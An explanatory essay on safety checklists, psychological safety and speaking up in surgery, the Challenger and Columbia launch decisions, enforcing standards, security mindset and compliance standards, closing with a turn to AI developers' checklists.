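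A surgeon's authority gets everyone's attention, but it also makes the surgeon harder to contradict. One American surgeon had taken over the pause before the first cut because the nurse-led version was not working. As the person about to start the operation, the surgeon could "make the whole room stop". But a nurse in New Zealand worried that if a surgeon rushed through the list, a nursing student in the corner who had seen something wrong would not speak up.

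In some hospitals, the anaesthetist leads the check while the patient is awake, the surgeon leads the one before the first cut, and the nurse leads the one at the end. Interviewees said sharing the lead made everyone take more responsibility, and a British surgeon argued that when one person leads every check, the others become "passive observers".

This arrangement has two weaknesses. It leaves the surgeon in control just before the first cut, when an objection could still prevent an operation on the wrong side. It also puts the nurse in charge of the final pause, which teams in Copenhagen and Britain were most likely to skip. A surgeon could instead use their authority to stop everyone, then let a nurse ask the questions so that the surgeon doesn't also set the pace of the answers. The most junior people could answer first.

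The interviews do not show which arrangement is best, because Elam and colleagues did not count objections or follow patients. They recruited people who had volunteered in an earlier survey, and then colleagues those people suggested, so they probably heard from staff with stronger views than average.

The hospital's finances can also limit what nurses can say. An Australian nurse explained that private hospitals treat the surgeon as the customer, because surgeons bring the patients and can take them elsewhere. Staff there were "not in a position" to insist that a surgeon stop and listen. How the pause is organised matters less when managers can't afford to lose a surgeon by backing a nurse.

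### Does better teamwork cause better results?

The most detailed survey evidence on this question comes from South Carolina's checklist programme. In *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist*, Singer, Berry and colleagues asked surgical staff about communication, respect, leadership and whether people felt able to assert themselves. In the 13 hospitals that repeated the survey after introducing the checklist, scores rose by an average of 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. Responses became less positive at one hospital, and staff at another felt less safe.

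Observers also watched 207 operations in ten hospitals. Teams rated higher for teamwork were more likely to complete at least 80% of the checklist. This was true of both simple checks, such as whether the patient had received antibiotics, and items meant to start a conversation. The programme recommended that different people rate the checklist and the teamwork, which reduces the risk that one person's general impression affects both scores. But the observers worked at the hospitals they were judging, and they rated teamwork as excellent in 74% of operations. Singer and colleagues suspected that some had missed poor behaviour or were reluctant to report it.

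Singer's team had not finished analysing deaths when they wrote their report. Haynes and Gawande later reported that deaths fell most where teamwork improved most. This could be because the checklist improved teamwork and better teamwork saved lives, but the pattern has several other possible explanations.

The hospitals may have been improving in many ways at once. Seeing fewer patients die may also make staff feel better about their colleagues, which could raise the scores. And a team that already works well may find the checklist easier to use, in which case the good teamwork came first. Singer and colleagues expected teamwork and checklist use to reinforce each other, but said they lacked the data to test whether improving one improved the other.

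Selection is a problem here too. Of the 64 hospitals that took part in the programme, 36 completed the first survey and only 13 had repeated it by September 2014. Some of the missing hospitals told the programme they wanted to achieve more before measuring their progress. If struggling hospitals held back, the average improvement among the rest would overstate the improvement across the programme. Fewer than half of the staff answered either survey, and the same people may not have answered both.

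Newer research often has the same difficulty. Abousoliman and Elgamal (2026), in *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior*, gave questionnaires to 288 nurses in Egypt and looked for links between leadership, psychological safety and speaking up. A one-time survey cannot show which of these came first. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety*, a review from the same year, suggests that a manager's behaviour affects psychological safety, which in turn affects a nurse's willingness to speak, but it presents this as its authors' interpretation, not a tested model.

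The order of events would be clearer if researchers randomly assigned some leaders to change their behaviour, counted how often people objected and then followed the patients. Such a study might not find that patients benefit. In the Brazilian intensive care trial, ratings of teamwork and safety climate rose without a clear fall in deaths. The Swiss surgeons' briefing looks more promising. Tschan and colleagues report that their earlier study, also a before-and-after comparison, found fewer deaths once surgeons began using it.

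Even if the briefing saved lives, speaking up may not have been the reason. Anaesthesia staff's scores for feeling informed rose by 0.73 points, about twice as much as their scores for ease of speaking up. Staff who know what to expect can prepare for it without having to challenge anyone.

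## Why do teams need high performance standards as well as permission to speak?

When a nurse says that a sponge is missing, the patient benefits only if the team stops. Psychological safety makes the nurse more likely to speak up. Whether the team stops depends on its performance standard, which is the quality of work it expects of every member and enforces. The argument for having both is strong, but few researchers have tested it directly, and the largest study partly contradicts it.

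### One missing sponge, four teams

Edmondson treats psychological safety and performance standards as separate dimensions, so a team can be high on one and low on the other. She names the four combinations in Quartz's *What psychological safety is not*, an extract from her book *The Fearless Organization*. Suppose the count at the end of an operation is one sponge short, and the surgeon has started to close the wound. The four teams might react like this:

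| Psychological safety | Standards | Edmondson's name | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Apathy zone | The nurse assumes nobody will act and ticks the box |
| High | Low | Comfort zone | The nurse mentions it, everyone agrees it was probably a miscount, and the surgeon keeps closing |
| Low | High | Anxiety zone | The nurse fears being blamed, so recounts alone and hopes the sponge turns up |
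| High | High | Learning zone | The nurse says the count is wrong, the surgeon stops, and the team looks for the sponge |

Edmondson worries most about the anxiety zone, which she considers far too common, but the comfort zone may be harder to detect. The team that left the sponge in the patient would get high marks from an observer who scored only whether people spoke and listened.

The grid is a way of sorting cases, with no fixed line between high and low. The same team may be strict about counting sponges and careless about introductions. As with culture in general, researchers can test the grid only by measuring both dimensions separately from the results.

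*When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022) studied 545 New York City schools, using more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers over three years. Schools did best when teachers felt relatively accountable for results but relatively low in psychological safety. Edmondson's grid places that combination in the anxiety zone, where performance should suffer.

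The result is less damaging than it sounds. Psych Safety's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?*, a commentary on a website about the subject, points out that the "low" schools still scored 2.6 on a four-point scale, so the study provides little evidence about frightened staff. Teachers also mostly work alone, whereas a surgeon depends on what other people notice. The study measured success by whether a school met a federal test-score target, which is very different from catching errors. Higgins and colleagues suggest that without accountability, people may use their freedom to complain about things that don't affect the work. In slides written before publication, Higgins had described psychological safety as strengthening the benefit of accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the published result.

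A smaller study bears more directly on checklists. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, surveyed 54 nursing teams about how much priority they gave to safety and how safe they felt admitting mistakes. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer treatment errors to their head nurse, and this link was stronger where psychological safety was higher. This fits the grid, because a standard should help more where people can discuss departures from it. But teams that felt safer admitting mistakes also reported more errors, probably because they hid fewer of them, though the study did not count unreported errors.

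### Can a team feel too safe?

*The limits of psychological safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) argues that a great deal of psychological safety can make people worse at routine work. The paper suggests that it draws attention towards new ideas and encourages people to experiment with tasks they should do the same way every time. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Peter Cappelli gives the example of a nurse who tries a different way of giving medicine. The argument is relevant to checklists because completing them is routine work too.

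Eldor and colleagues report that performance rose with psychological safety up to a moderate level and declined at high levels. Collective accountability, the shared experience of answering for the group's decisions and actions, reduced the decline. Their paper combines five studies. Three covered individuals: 474 employees of knowledge-based companies, 301 hospital nurses and 365 employees in a biomedical start-up setting. The fourth covered 82 units of a high-tech company, and the fifth followed 229 shops in a retail chain over four years.

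The evidence for a decline is weak, however. Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* notes that in the three studies that give a figure, the downturn began at or above the 97th percentile of psychological safety. In a sample the size of the nurse study, the top 3% is nine people. Between the average and that point, more safety went with better performance. The supporting calculations used an equation of this form, where S is psychological safety:

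performance = a + b × S + c × S²

For performance to rise and then fall, c must be negative. Psych Safety reports that c was positive for six of the seven outcomes. The predicted effect of accountability was statistically significant for only one of four outcomes.

The retail study is the best of the five because it measured performance with secret shoppers and revenue per hour instead of a supervisor's opinion. In shops with little shared accountability, more psychological safety went with worse service and lower productivity. The study covers only one chain, and shops differ from operating rooms, but the result is roughly what Edmondson would expect of the comfort zone. Psych Safety has an obvious interest in defending the concept, but it concludes only that the paper neither establishes a decline at high levels of safety nor rules one out.

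The dispute is partly about definitions. Cappelli doubts that anyone could still feel psychologically safe after their boss gave them a bad appraisal they deserved. Edmondson would say that they could, if they still felt able to ask questions and disagree. In *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), she and Michaela Kerrissey, also at Harvard, reject the ideas that psychological safety means being nice, getting one's way or keeping one's job, that it conflicts with accountability, that a policy can create it, and that it has to start at the top. Leaders had told them of useful debates that ended when someone whose idea met resistance called the discussion psychologically unsafe. A surgeon could make the same complaint about a nurse who insists on a recount.

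Psych Safety's summary of the article mentions a Google employee who criticised the 2023 layoffs at a company meeting. Some colleagues thought the layoffs had violated psychological safety, but Edmondson and Kerrissey took the public criticism as a sign that employees had it. (Both have done paid consulting for Google.) Even if researchers define the term clearly, employees may take "safe" to mean "comfortable" when they answer surveys, so a team with a high score could be in either the comfort zone or the learning zone.

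### The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings failed to seal it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the accident as the end of a "gradual slide into disaster". For years, O-rings had come back from flights with damage that the design did not allow for, and technical experts had repeatedly judged it acceptable.

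Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the rules because nothing bad has followed yet. Something similar probably happened to the Bedford pilots who stopped checking their controls. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture among the causes in Vaughan's account. The standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it, because each safe flight makes the next exception look more reasonable.

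Safe flights are weaker evidence than they seem. Challenger was on the shuttle's 25th mission. If a hazard destroyed one flight in 25 on average, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be:

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

So NASA could easily have had a perfect record with a risk that no sensible manager would accept.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, spoke up, and Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (about 12°C). Allan McDonald, a Thiokol employee, told the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident that the data did not prove cold would make the seals fail, but some of it suggested that cold made failure more likely, and the forecast temperature was far outside the company's experience. NASA did not accept the advice and asked for more data.

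NASA had some reason to doubt Thiokol's recommendation against launching. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains that Thiokol had used the same data to support earlier launches, and that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol then asked for a private discussion, in which its senior managers reversed the recommendation. The engineers still opposed the launch, but the Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about this opposition, the original written advice or the recent history of O-ring problems. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

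It is therefore hard to blame the disaster mainly on silence, because the managers had already heard the objection. More psychological safety might have encouraged an engineer to go over their heads, but it mattered more who had to prove their case. When the data are inconclusive, a launch goes ahead if engineers must prove that it is dangerous, but is delayed if managers must prove that it is safe. Years of accepting damaged O-rings had made flying the normal choice, so the engineers had to make a case for stopping that their data could not support.

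The problem was worse because Thiokol's managers could overrule their engineers without telling the people at the top of NASA, and they were answering to a customer that had just rejected the company's advice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Challenger in its advice to organisations that build AI, and recommends making room for "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers. That may help, but Thiokol already had people making the right criticism, and they had no power to stop the launch.

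In 2003, engineers faced the same burden of proof after foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Managers required them to show that the strike made the flight unsafe, according to Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia*. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed another crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

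The board endorsed Vaughan's explanation, but this was not independent confirmation, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter of its report, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The evidence is also selective, since investigators look for normalised deviance after disasters and rarely study the many exceptions that organisations accept without harm. The idea is better at explaining how a standard can slip unnoticed than at predicting which exceptions will lead to deaths.

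### When should someone be punished?

A standard that nobody enforces will probably slip, but fear of punishment makes people hide errors. In 2009 Peter Pronovost, who had led the Michigan programme, and Robert Wachter, another patient-safety specialist, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals had become too reluctant to hold individuals responsible. They agreed that well-meaning people cause most errors, and that avoiding blame had encouraged staff to disclose them. But they objected to withholding blame from people who repeatedly ignore a rule they know and can follow.

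Their main example was hand washing. In The Health Care Blog's *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009), Wachter wrote that compliance at most hospitals was between 30% and 70%, even with gel dispensers everywhere. His hospital would suspend him for not signing his discharge notes but would do nothing if he didn't clean his hands for five years.

Wachter and Pronovost wanted hospitals to fix faults in the system first, then try training and counselling, and punish people only if they still ignored safety rules. They suggested that staff who persistently failed to wash their hands lose the right to treat patients for a week without pay, and that surgeons who repeatedly skipped the pause before surgery lose access to the operating room for two weeks without pay (Claims Journal, 2009).

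Hand washing may be a poor example for their case. If half the staff break a rule, something is probably wrong with the system or with what everyone considers normal, and punishing individuals looks arbitrary. Critics told Wachter that he would have to fire half the doctors. He replied in *Is it time to put “no blame” in the corner?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2009) that suspending one would probably be enough, but he knew of no hospital that had tried such penalties for breaking safety rules of this kind. Some managers interviewed for *A qualitative study of senior hospital managers’ views* were also uncomfortable treating missed hand washing as a deliberate choice.

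Wachter's comparison with aviation also overstates how reliably pilots enforce checklists. The airline captain Chesley Sullenberger told him that if a pilot refused to complete a checklist, the co-pilot would refuse to take off and the airline would fire the pilot. But colleagues can enforce a standard only if they still hold it themselves, and at Bedford both pilots skipped the check for months without either stopping the other.

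In *How fearless organizations succeed*, Edmondson accepts punishment in much the same cases as Wachter and Pronovost. She allows fines and even dismissal when someone keeps breaking a clear rule despite earlier attempts to correct them, but she warns that organisations punish far too readily. Managers usually tell her that 1% to 4% of failures deserve blame, but that their organisations treat 70% to 90% as blameworthy. These are informal answers from audiences, not survey results, but a gap that large would explain why people conceal mistakes.

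### A senior surgeon who skips the pause

If nurses report that a senior surgeon often makes the first cut without pausing for the checklist, the hospital should first watch several operations, since a completed form may not show what happened. It should also watch other surgeons who work with the same staff and equipment. If most of them skip the pause too, the checklist or its timing is probably at fault, and suspending one surgeon wouldn't fix the problem.

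If the others manage the pause and this surgeon does not, a manager should ask why. The surgeon may have misunderstood the rule, or may know of a difficulty that nobody else has mentioned. If so, training or a change to the procedure may be enough. If the surgeon thinks the pause is a waste of time, the manager should explain the reason for it and give a written warning that states what will happen next time. A further refusal would justify the two-week suspension.

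A surgeon who forgets once to ask about antibiotics, after a long night, has made a slip, and the hospital should respond by making the question harder to miss. Repeatedly refusing to pause for the checklist should carry the same penalty whether or not a patient was hurt. If the hospital waits for an injury before it acts, every safe operation will seem to confirm that the surgeon was right, much as the shuttle's safe flights seemed to confirm NASA's judgement.

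In *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (2011), Neerukonda notes that suspension has drawbacks, including postponed operations, and that American hospitals, like private ones in Australia, avoid confronting doctors for fear of losing them. Neerukonda contrasts individual penalties with Gawande's preference for holding the whole team accountable, which doctors may find easier to accept. But shared responsibility is fair only if everyone can act on it, so a nurse should not have to answer for a pause that the surgeon refused to allow.

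### Making the standard hold

A checklist works under pressure only if the team knows in advance which answer means "stop". "Check that the seals are safe" leaves room for argument on the night of the launch, whereas "Do not launch below 53°F unless tests show that the seals work at that temperature" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Strict thresholds will sometimes cause delays that prove unnecessary, so a team should reserve them for irreversible failures. It should also define any emergency exceptions in advance and review each use.

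The rule has to apply to senior people as well. Wachter wanted hospitals to enforce it equally for a ward nurse and the chief of neurosurgery. In Leroy and colleagues' study, teams whose head nurse acted on his or her own statements about safety gave it a higher priority and felt safer admitting mistakes. A leader who follows the rules may therefore strengthen both, although the survey cannot establish that the leader caused the difference.

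Someone also needs the authority to stop the work. Edmondson describes how Cynthia Carroll, who became chief executive of the mining company Anglo American in 2007, demanded zero deaths after nearly 200 in the previous five years. When colleagues did not take her seriously, she closed one of the most dangerous mines. Managers then asked the workers what a workplace of "care and respect" would require, and the company retrained more than 30,000 people. Carroll thus combined a strict standard with a real invitation to speak. Deaths fell from 44 in 2006 to 17 in 2011, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to her.

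Carroll could close a mine because she ran the company, but a nurse who stops a surgeon needs managers' support, even when the alarm turns out to be false. A rule like Michigan's, which lets a nurse stop the work, should also set out how the work restarts. If a surgeon or project manager can overrule the person who stopped it, that person is in the same position as Thiokol's engineers. The work should resume when the team has found the missing sponge or met another condition it agreed in advance.

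## What does a security mindset catch that a checklist misses?

A team can complete its checklist honestly, speak freely and enforce high standards, and still miss a danger that isn't on the list. Security engineers worry about this more than surgeons do, because attackers look for whatever the list leaves out. A security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, including in unlisted ways. It can reveal gaps in a checklist and false assumptions behind it. But an organisation still needs basic checks, because many attackers succeed through well-known weaknesses. There is also little evidence on how to get a whole organisation to adopt a security mindset.

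### Ants by post

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes this mindset in *The Security Mindset* (2008). When he and a friend opened a toy ant farm, they found no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post some. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would "send a tube of live ants to anyone you tell them to".

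Bruce Schneier argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. A student on a security course at the University of Washington noticed that she could collect her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. She wondered who else could collect it, whereas most customers would be pleased that it was so easy. She needed no technical knowledge to ask that question, but judging how much it mattered would require knowing about, for example, the dealership's insurance.

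Some readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure too. One of them, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study failures that nobody intends, such as a flood weakening the soil under a building, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent person causes on purpose. He added that accidents are often far more common, so the engineer's advice may be more useful in practice.

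People with a security mindset also distrust failures that look harmless, as Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* explains. Some companies sent emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming replies would disappear. Someone registered the domain and began receiving bounced messages, some containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have prevented this, even without foreseeing it, by using an address they controlled.

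### An attacker can read the list

Surgical errors don't adapt to what a checklist covers. If an operation can go wrong in 100 equally likely ways and the checklist stops 95 of them, it prevents 95% of the failures. But a list that blocks 95 of 100 ways to attack a computer network won't stop an attacker who knows what it covers, because they will use one of the other five.

Even an attacker who has never seen the list can keep trying. If each attempt uses one of the 100 ways at random, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts finds a gap is:

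1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

This makes lists look worse than they are, because real attackers have limited time and skill, and the five remaining ways may be much harder than the others. Many attackers will give up or choose an easier target.

Testing has the same weakness as a list. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the average wait for a bad one would be:

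10²⁴⁰⁰ ÷ 10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10²²⁹¹ seconds

The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old, so random testing would never find the fault. Someone who understood the program might be able to work out a bad input directly.

### Hiding the password file, or not needing to

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining particular attacks and blocking each of them. The harder one is making a system's safety depend on a few clearly stated assumptions, so that there are fewer assumptions that could turn out to be false.

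His main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. But the system can still decrypt the passwords, and an attacker may find a way to make it do that. A better programmer stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the system scrambles what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file. The file is still worth hiding, in case the scrambling has a flaw or a user has chosen a password that is easy to guess.

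Extra layers of protection can also give false comfort. Suppose a programmer hides seven keys, and an attacker needs all of them and has a 10% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a one in ten million chance of success (0.1⁷). But if there is also a 1% chance of finding a bug that exposes the whole disk, including all seven keys, the risk is at least one in a hundred, which is 100,000 times higher. Kroll and colleagues describe the same error in safety engineering, where organisations multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components and dismiss the result as negligible.

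Yudkowsky's distinction is useful, but he supports it with an invented conversation and gives no evidence that people with the harder skill build safer systems. In the dialogue, a sceptic objects that hashing may be a cleverer idea than hiding keys, not a different way of thinking, and the expert concedes that the boundary may be fuzzy. An organisation doesn't need to settle this to ask which assumption any proposed safeguard would make unnecessary.

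### A supplier who answers yes to everything

Suppose a shop sends a security questionnaire to its card payment processor, which truthfully answers yes to all five questions. The gaps below are adapted from *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), which reports similar ones in real security standards.

| Question | Why "yes" is true | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
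| Do you protect the network that holds card data? | Strong controls surround that part of the network | Break into the unprotected office network and work across |
| Do you keep an inventory of devices? | Staff list every device they find | Connect a device and have staff list it as legitimate |
| Do you restrict card data to people who need it? | A manager approves each employee | Take over a program whose access nobody reviewed |
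| Can you restore your systems from backups? | Staff have a procedure and follow it | Get back in through a backup made after the break-in |
| Do you review access rules after significant changes? | Nobody has called any change "significant" | Exploit a weakness that a "minor" change created |

An attacker might start with an old office server that the questionnaire doesn't cover, then reach the card data through a reporting program that runs on both the office network and the card network. When staff notice, they restore last week's backup, which already contains the attacker's software. All of this can happen even though the supplier answered every question truthfully. Stevens and colleagues thought that an attack from a neighbouring network would seldom succeed, because it needs several weaknesses at once, but that it would do critical damage if it did.

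Someone with a security mindset would ask the supplier to write down what has to be true for the card data to stay safe. One line would probably be "nothing on the office network can reach the card network". Someone could then test that claim, and the reporting program would show that it was false.

A true checklist answer can also go out of date. Auditors certified the US retailer Target as meeting the payment card industry's standard in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. Stevens and colleagues use the case to illustrate how organisations can prepare for an audit and then neglect security until the next one. We can't tell from the dates alone whether Target did this, but its certification was little guarantee of security two months later.

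### Looking for faults in the standards themselves

Stevens and colleagues went line by line through three US standards, which cover federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid. They assumed that an organisation followed every rule exactly, then looked for what could still go wrong. They found 148 problems and asked four compliance experts to assess 49. The experts confirmed 36 from experience, thought another 10 plausible and rejected three. The researchers had prioritised the more serious problems when choosing the 49, so the experts might have confirmed a different share of the full 148.

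Some rules made security worse. The tax standard required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to keep the new ones written down near their computers.

Standards bodies often say they never meant their standards to be checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors use them that way. In New York City, the compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one audit. The city's cyber command had closed some gaps by doing more than the standard required. A board reviewed every request to change the system, and security staff received an alert whenever a new device joined the network.

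Such extra measures seem to be common. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 security professionals, and 37 said their organisations went beyond the rules. Only 10 thought compliance programmes were enough for even basic security. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and recommendations, so the respondents may take security more seriously than most.

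### Do the rules reduce breaches?

American hospitals provide some of the best evidence because they have to disclose breaches. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) studied 243 hospitals. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with poorly developed security operations, but made no difference in those with mature operations. The 2009 study of the surgical checklist found a similar pattern with antibiotics. However, Kwon and Johnson measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it, which may be more favourable than an observer would find.

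Why a hospital spends money on security may matter too. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes a larger study of 2,386 hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested before a breach had fewer security failures than those that invested in response to one, but early investment helped less when outside pressure prompted it. Regulators may therefore be able to make a hospital buy protection but not use it well. However, hospitals that invest voluntarily are probably also better run, which may explain some of the difference. The results of South Carolina's voluntary checklist programme had the same problem.

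Taking security seriously may not bring quick results. In the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018), the business professor Emily Block compares some hospitals to a homeowner who displays an alarm company's sign but never turns on the alarm. Her team found that these hospitals at first had fewer breaches than hospitals that made a more serious effort, although deeper integration helped in the long run. Some of the early difference could be because hospitals that take security seriously discover breaches that others would miss, just as nursing teams that feel safe report more errors.

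### The case for basic checks

Schneier's *Mickens on Security* quotes the computer scientist James Mickens, who jokes that everyone's adversary is either Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, or "not-Mossad". Mickens says that a good password and not answering dubious emails will probably be enough against "not-Mossad".

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also promotes basic precautions. Its certification scheme, Cyber Essentials, covers five: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who has access to what, and defences against malicious software. None of these requires anyone to imagine a new kind of attack. An organisation should take these precautions first, and everywhere, because attackers who can make many attempts are likely to find a step that somebody skipped.

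Even a very large technology company can miss a basic step. In 2023 Chinese government hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read senior US officials' messages. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that a signing key from 2016, of a kind that helps a system confirm who a user is, was still active in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack*. Combined with another flaw, the key could have given the hackers access to any account on the service.

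Retiring old keys is a routine precaution that belongs on a checklist, and Microsoft needed that check. It also needed someone with a security mindset to ask what would happen if a thief got a key anyway, and why one key could open so much.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board called the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", in a summary quoted by Schneier (2024) in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. But the board based its verdict on the culture partly on Microsoft's "avoidable errors", so it can't use the culture as an independent explanation for those errors.

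Microsoft has since made large changes through its Secure Future Initiative (SFI). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months. Every employee now has a security goal tied to their performance review, and 99% have completed the compulsory training, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) warns that when the company closes one path, attackers move to the next.

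These figures measure effort, and the training figure is a form of reported compliance. They don't show whether an engineer who found an old key today could delay a product launch until someone retired it. The performance reviews may matter more, but only if managers use them to reward people for raising such problems, not just for completing training.

### Strict rules or room for judgement?

Regulators have to decide how much of this to put into rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care for lessons that companies training the most capable AI models could use. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, although few were current employees of AI companies.

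Some regimes prescribe exact measures, which are easier to understand and enforce. Interviewees complained that strict rules can lead companies to tick boxes and assume they are secure. Other regimes set a goal and let each organisation decide how to meet it. If a university stores dangerous chemicals in one building, for example, controlling access to that building makes more sense than fencing off an open campus. But this approach requires expertise from both organisations and inspectors. Small health-care providers struggled to write the risk assessments that US privacy law requires, and inspectors have to judge whether each plan is good enough.

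Someone independent has to check compliance, whichever kind of rule a regulator chooses. The US health department at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves, then found widespread non-compliance when it began to audit them. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The imaginary payment supplier answered truthfully, but many real questionnaires probably fail because people wrongly answer "yes".

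Checks can be poor too. Some of the scanning tools used for the payment card standard missed known weaknesses, so organisations received certificates while serious problems remained. The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for the chemical industry in more than a decade.

Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards as the most secure and most burdensome of four options for AI companies. Industry-run certification would cost less but would probably be weaker, because companies could refuse to join if the standards were too strict. These ratings rest on judgement, because there was too little public data on how well organisations under each regime resisted attacks to tell which regime had produced the best security.

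### Can an organisation appoint its own sceptics?

Schneier thinks cryptography is far easier to teach than a security mindset, though he believes anyone can practise by looking at things as an attacker would. Yudkowsky mentions a professor who set an exam question asking for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. Neither offers evidence that people trained like this build safer systems.

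It may help to have different people build a system and attack it. Emmett Shear, a programmer and company founder, commented under Schneier's essay that he could not do both on the same day, and that trying gave him a headache. Builders also have deadlines and want their work to succeed, so a colleague without those pressures may find it easier to look for faults.

An appointed critic can still be useless if nobody has to listen. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, compares using an adviser with little influence to building a house while touching the bricks only with tweezers. He thinks the person with the security mindset should be at least a co-founder if the project is of a truly new kind. That is too demanding for most organisations, but Thiokol's engineers raised a correct objection and it achieved little because managers could overrule them. Kroll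 and colleagues also recommend senior, dedicated roles for safety staff.

People may also ignore a critic who is only playing a part. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the others to produce more and better ideas. Assigning a random team member to be the critic is therefore likely to achieve less than protecting the person who already has doubts.

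But the experiment measured how people think in a discussion, not whether they find a hidden flaw. A hired tester who breaks into the card network doesn't have to be sincere, because the break-in shows that the flaw exists. So organisations should let their critics test the system as well as argue about it. They can also build the questions into ordinary work, as New York's cyber command did with its board for reviewing changes. In "threat modelling", for example, a team works out who might attack, what they would want and how they could get it. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues cite a study at the same New York organisation, which found that threat modelling brought clear benefits for little time and money.

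### Making the argument for safety explicit

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, together with the evidence. A questionnaire starts from the reviewer's questions, while an assurance case starts from a claim that the developer has to defend. For the payment supplier, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** an outsider who breaks into the office network cannot read card data.
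- **Argument:** no computer or program connects the two networks.
- **Evidence:** testers searched for connections last month and tried to cross from one network to the other.
- **Assumptions:** the testers knew about every program, and nobody has added a connection since.

A reviewer can challenge any of these lines. The reporting program would disprove the argument, and a new connection would make last month's evidence outdated. Yudkowsky similarly advises writing down the "safety-story" behind a system and checking whether its factual assumptions are true. He warns against assumptions such as "the login system keeps out attackers", which only restate what the writer hopes will happen.

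The main danger is that the people writing the case want it to succeed, so they may collect supporting evidence and overlook a critical assumption. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the 737 MAX 8 airliner. That argument assumed the subsystem worked the same way on both aircraft. There were key differences, which nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

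A reviewer with a security mindset would have asked what was different about the airliner. To get an answer, the reviewer would also have needed access to the design, enough time to study it and the authority to withhold approval. Without these, an assurance case, though longer than a questionnaire, can likewise become what Kroll and colleagues call "symbolic compliance".

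## Which checklists and questionnaires do AI developers use, and do they change decisions?

AI developers fill in checklists and questionnaires when they publish research, document a model, plan a product or prepare to release one. Some practitioners say these forms made them notice problems they would have missed, but few forms give anyone clear authority to stop the work. Researchers have rarely tested whether a form changed what a company built or released.

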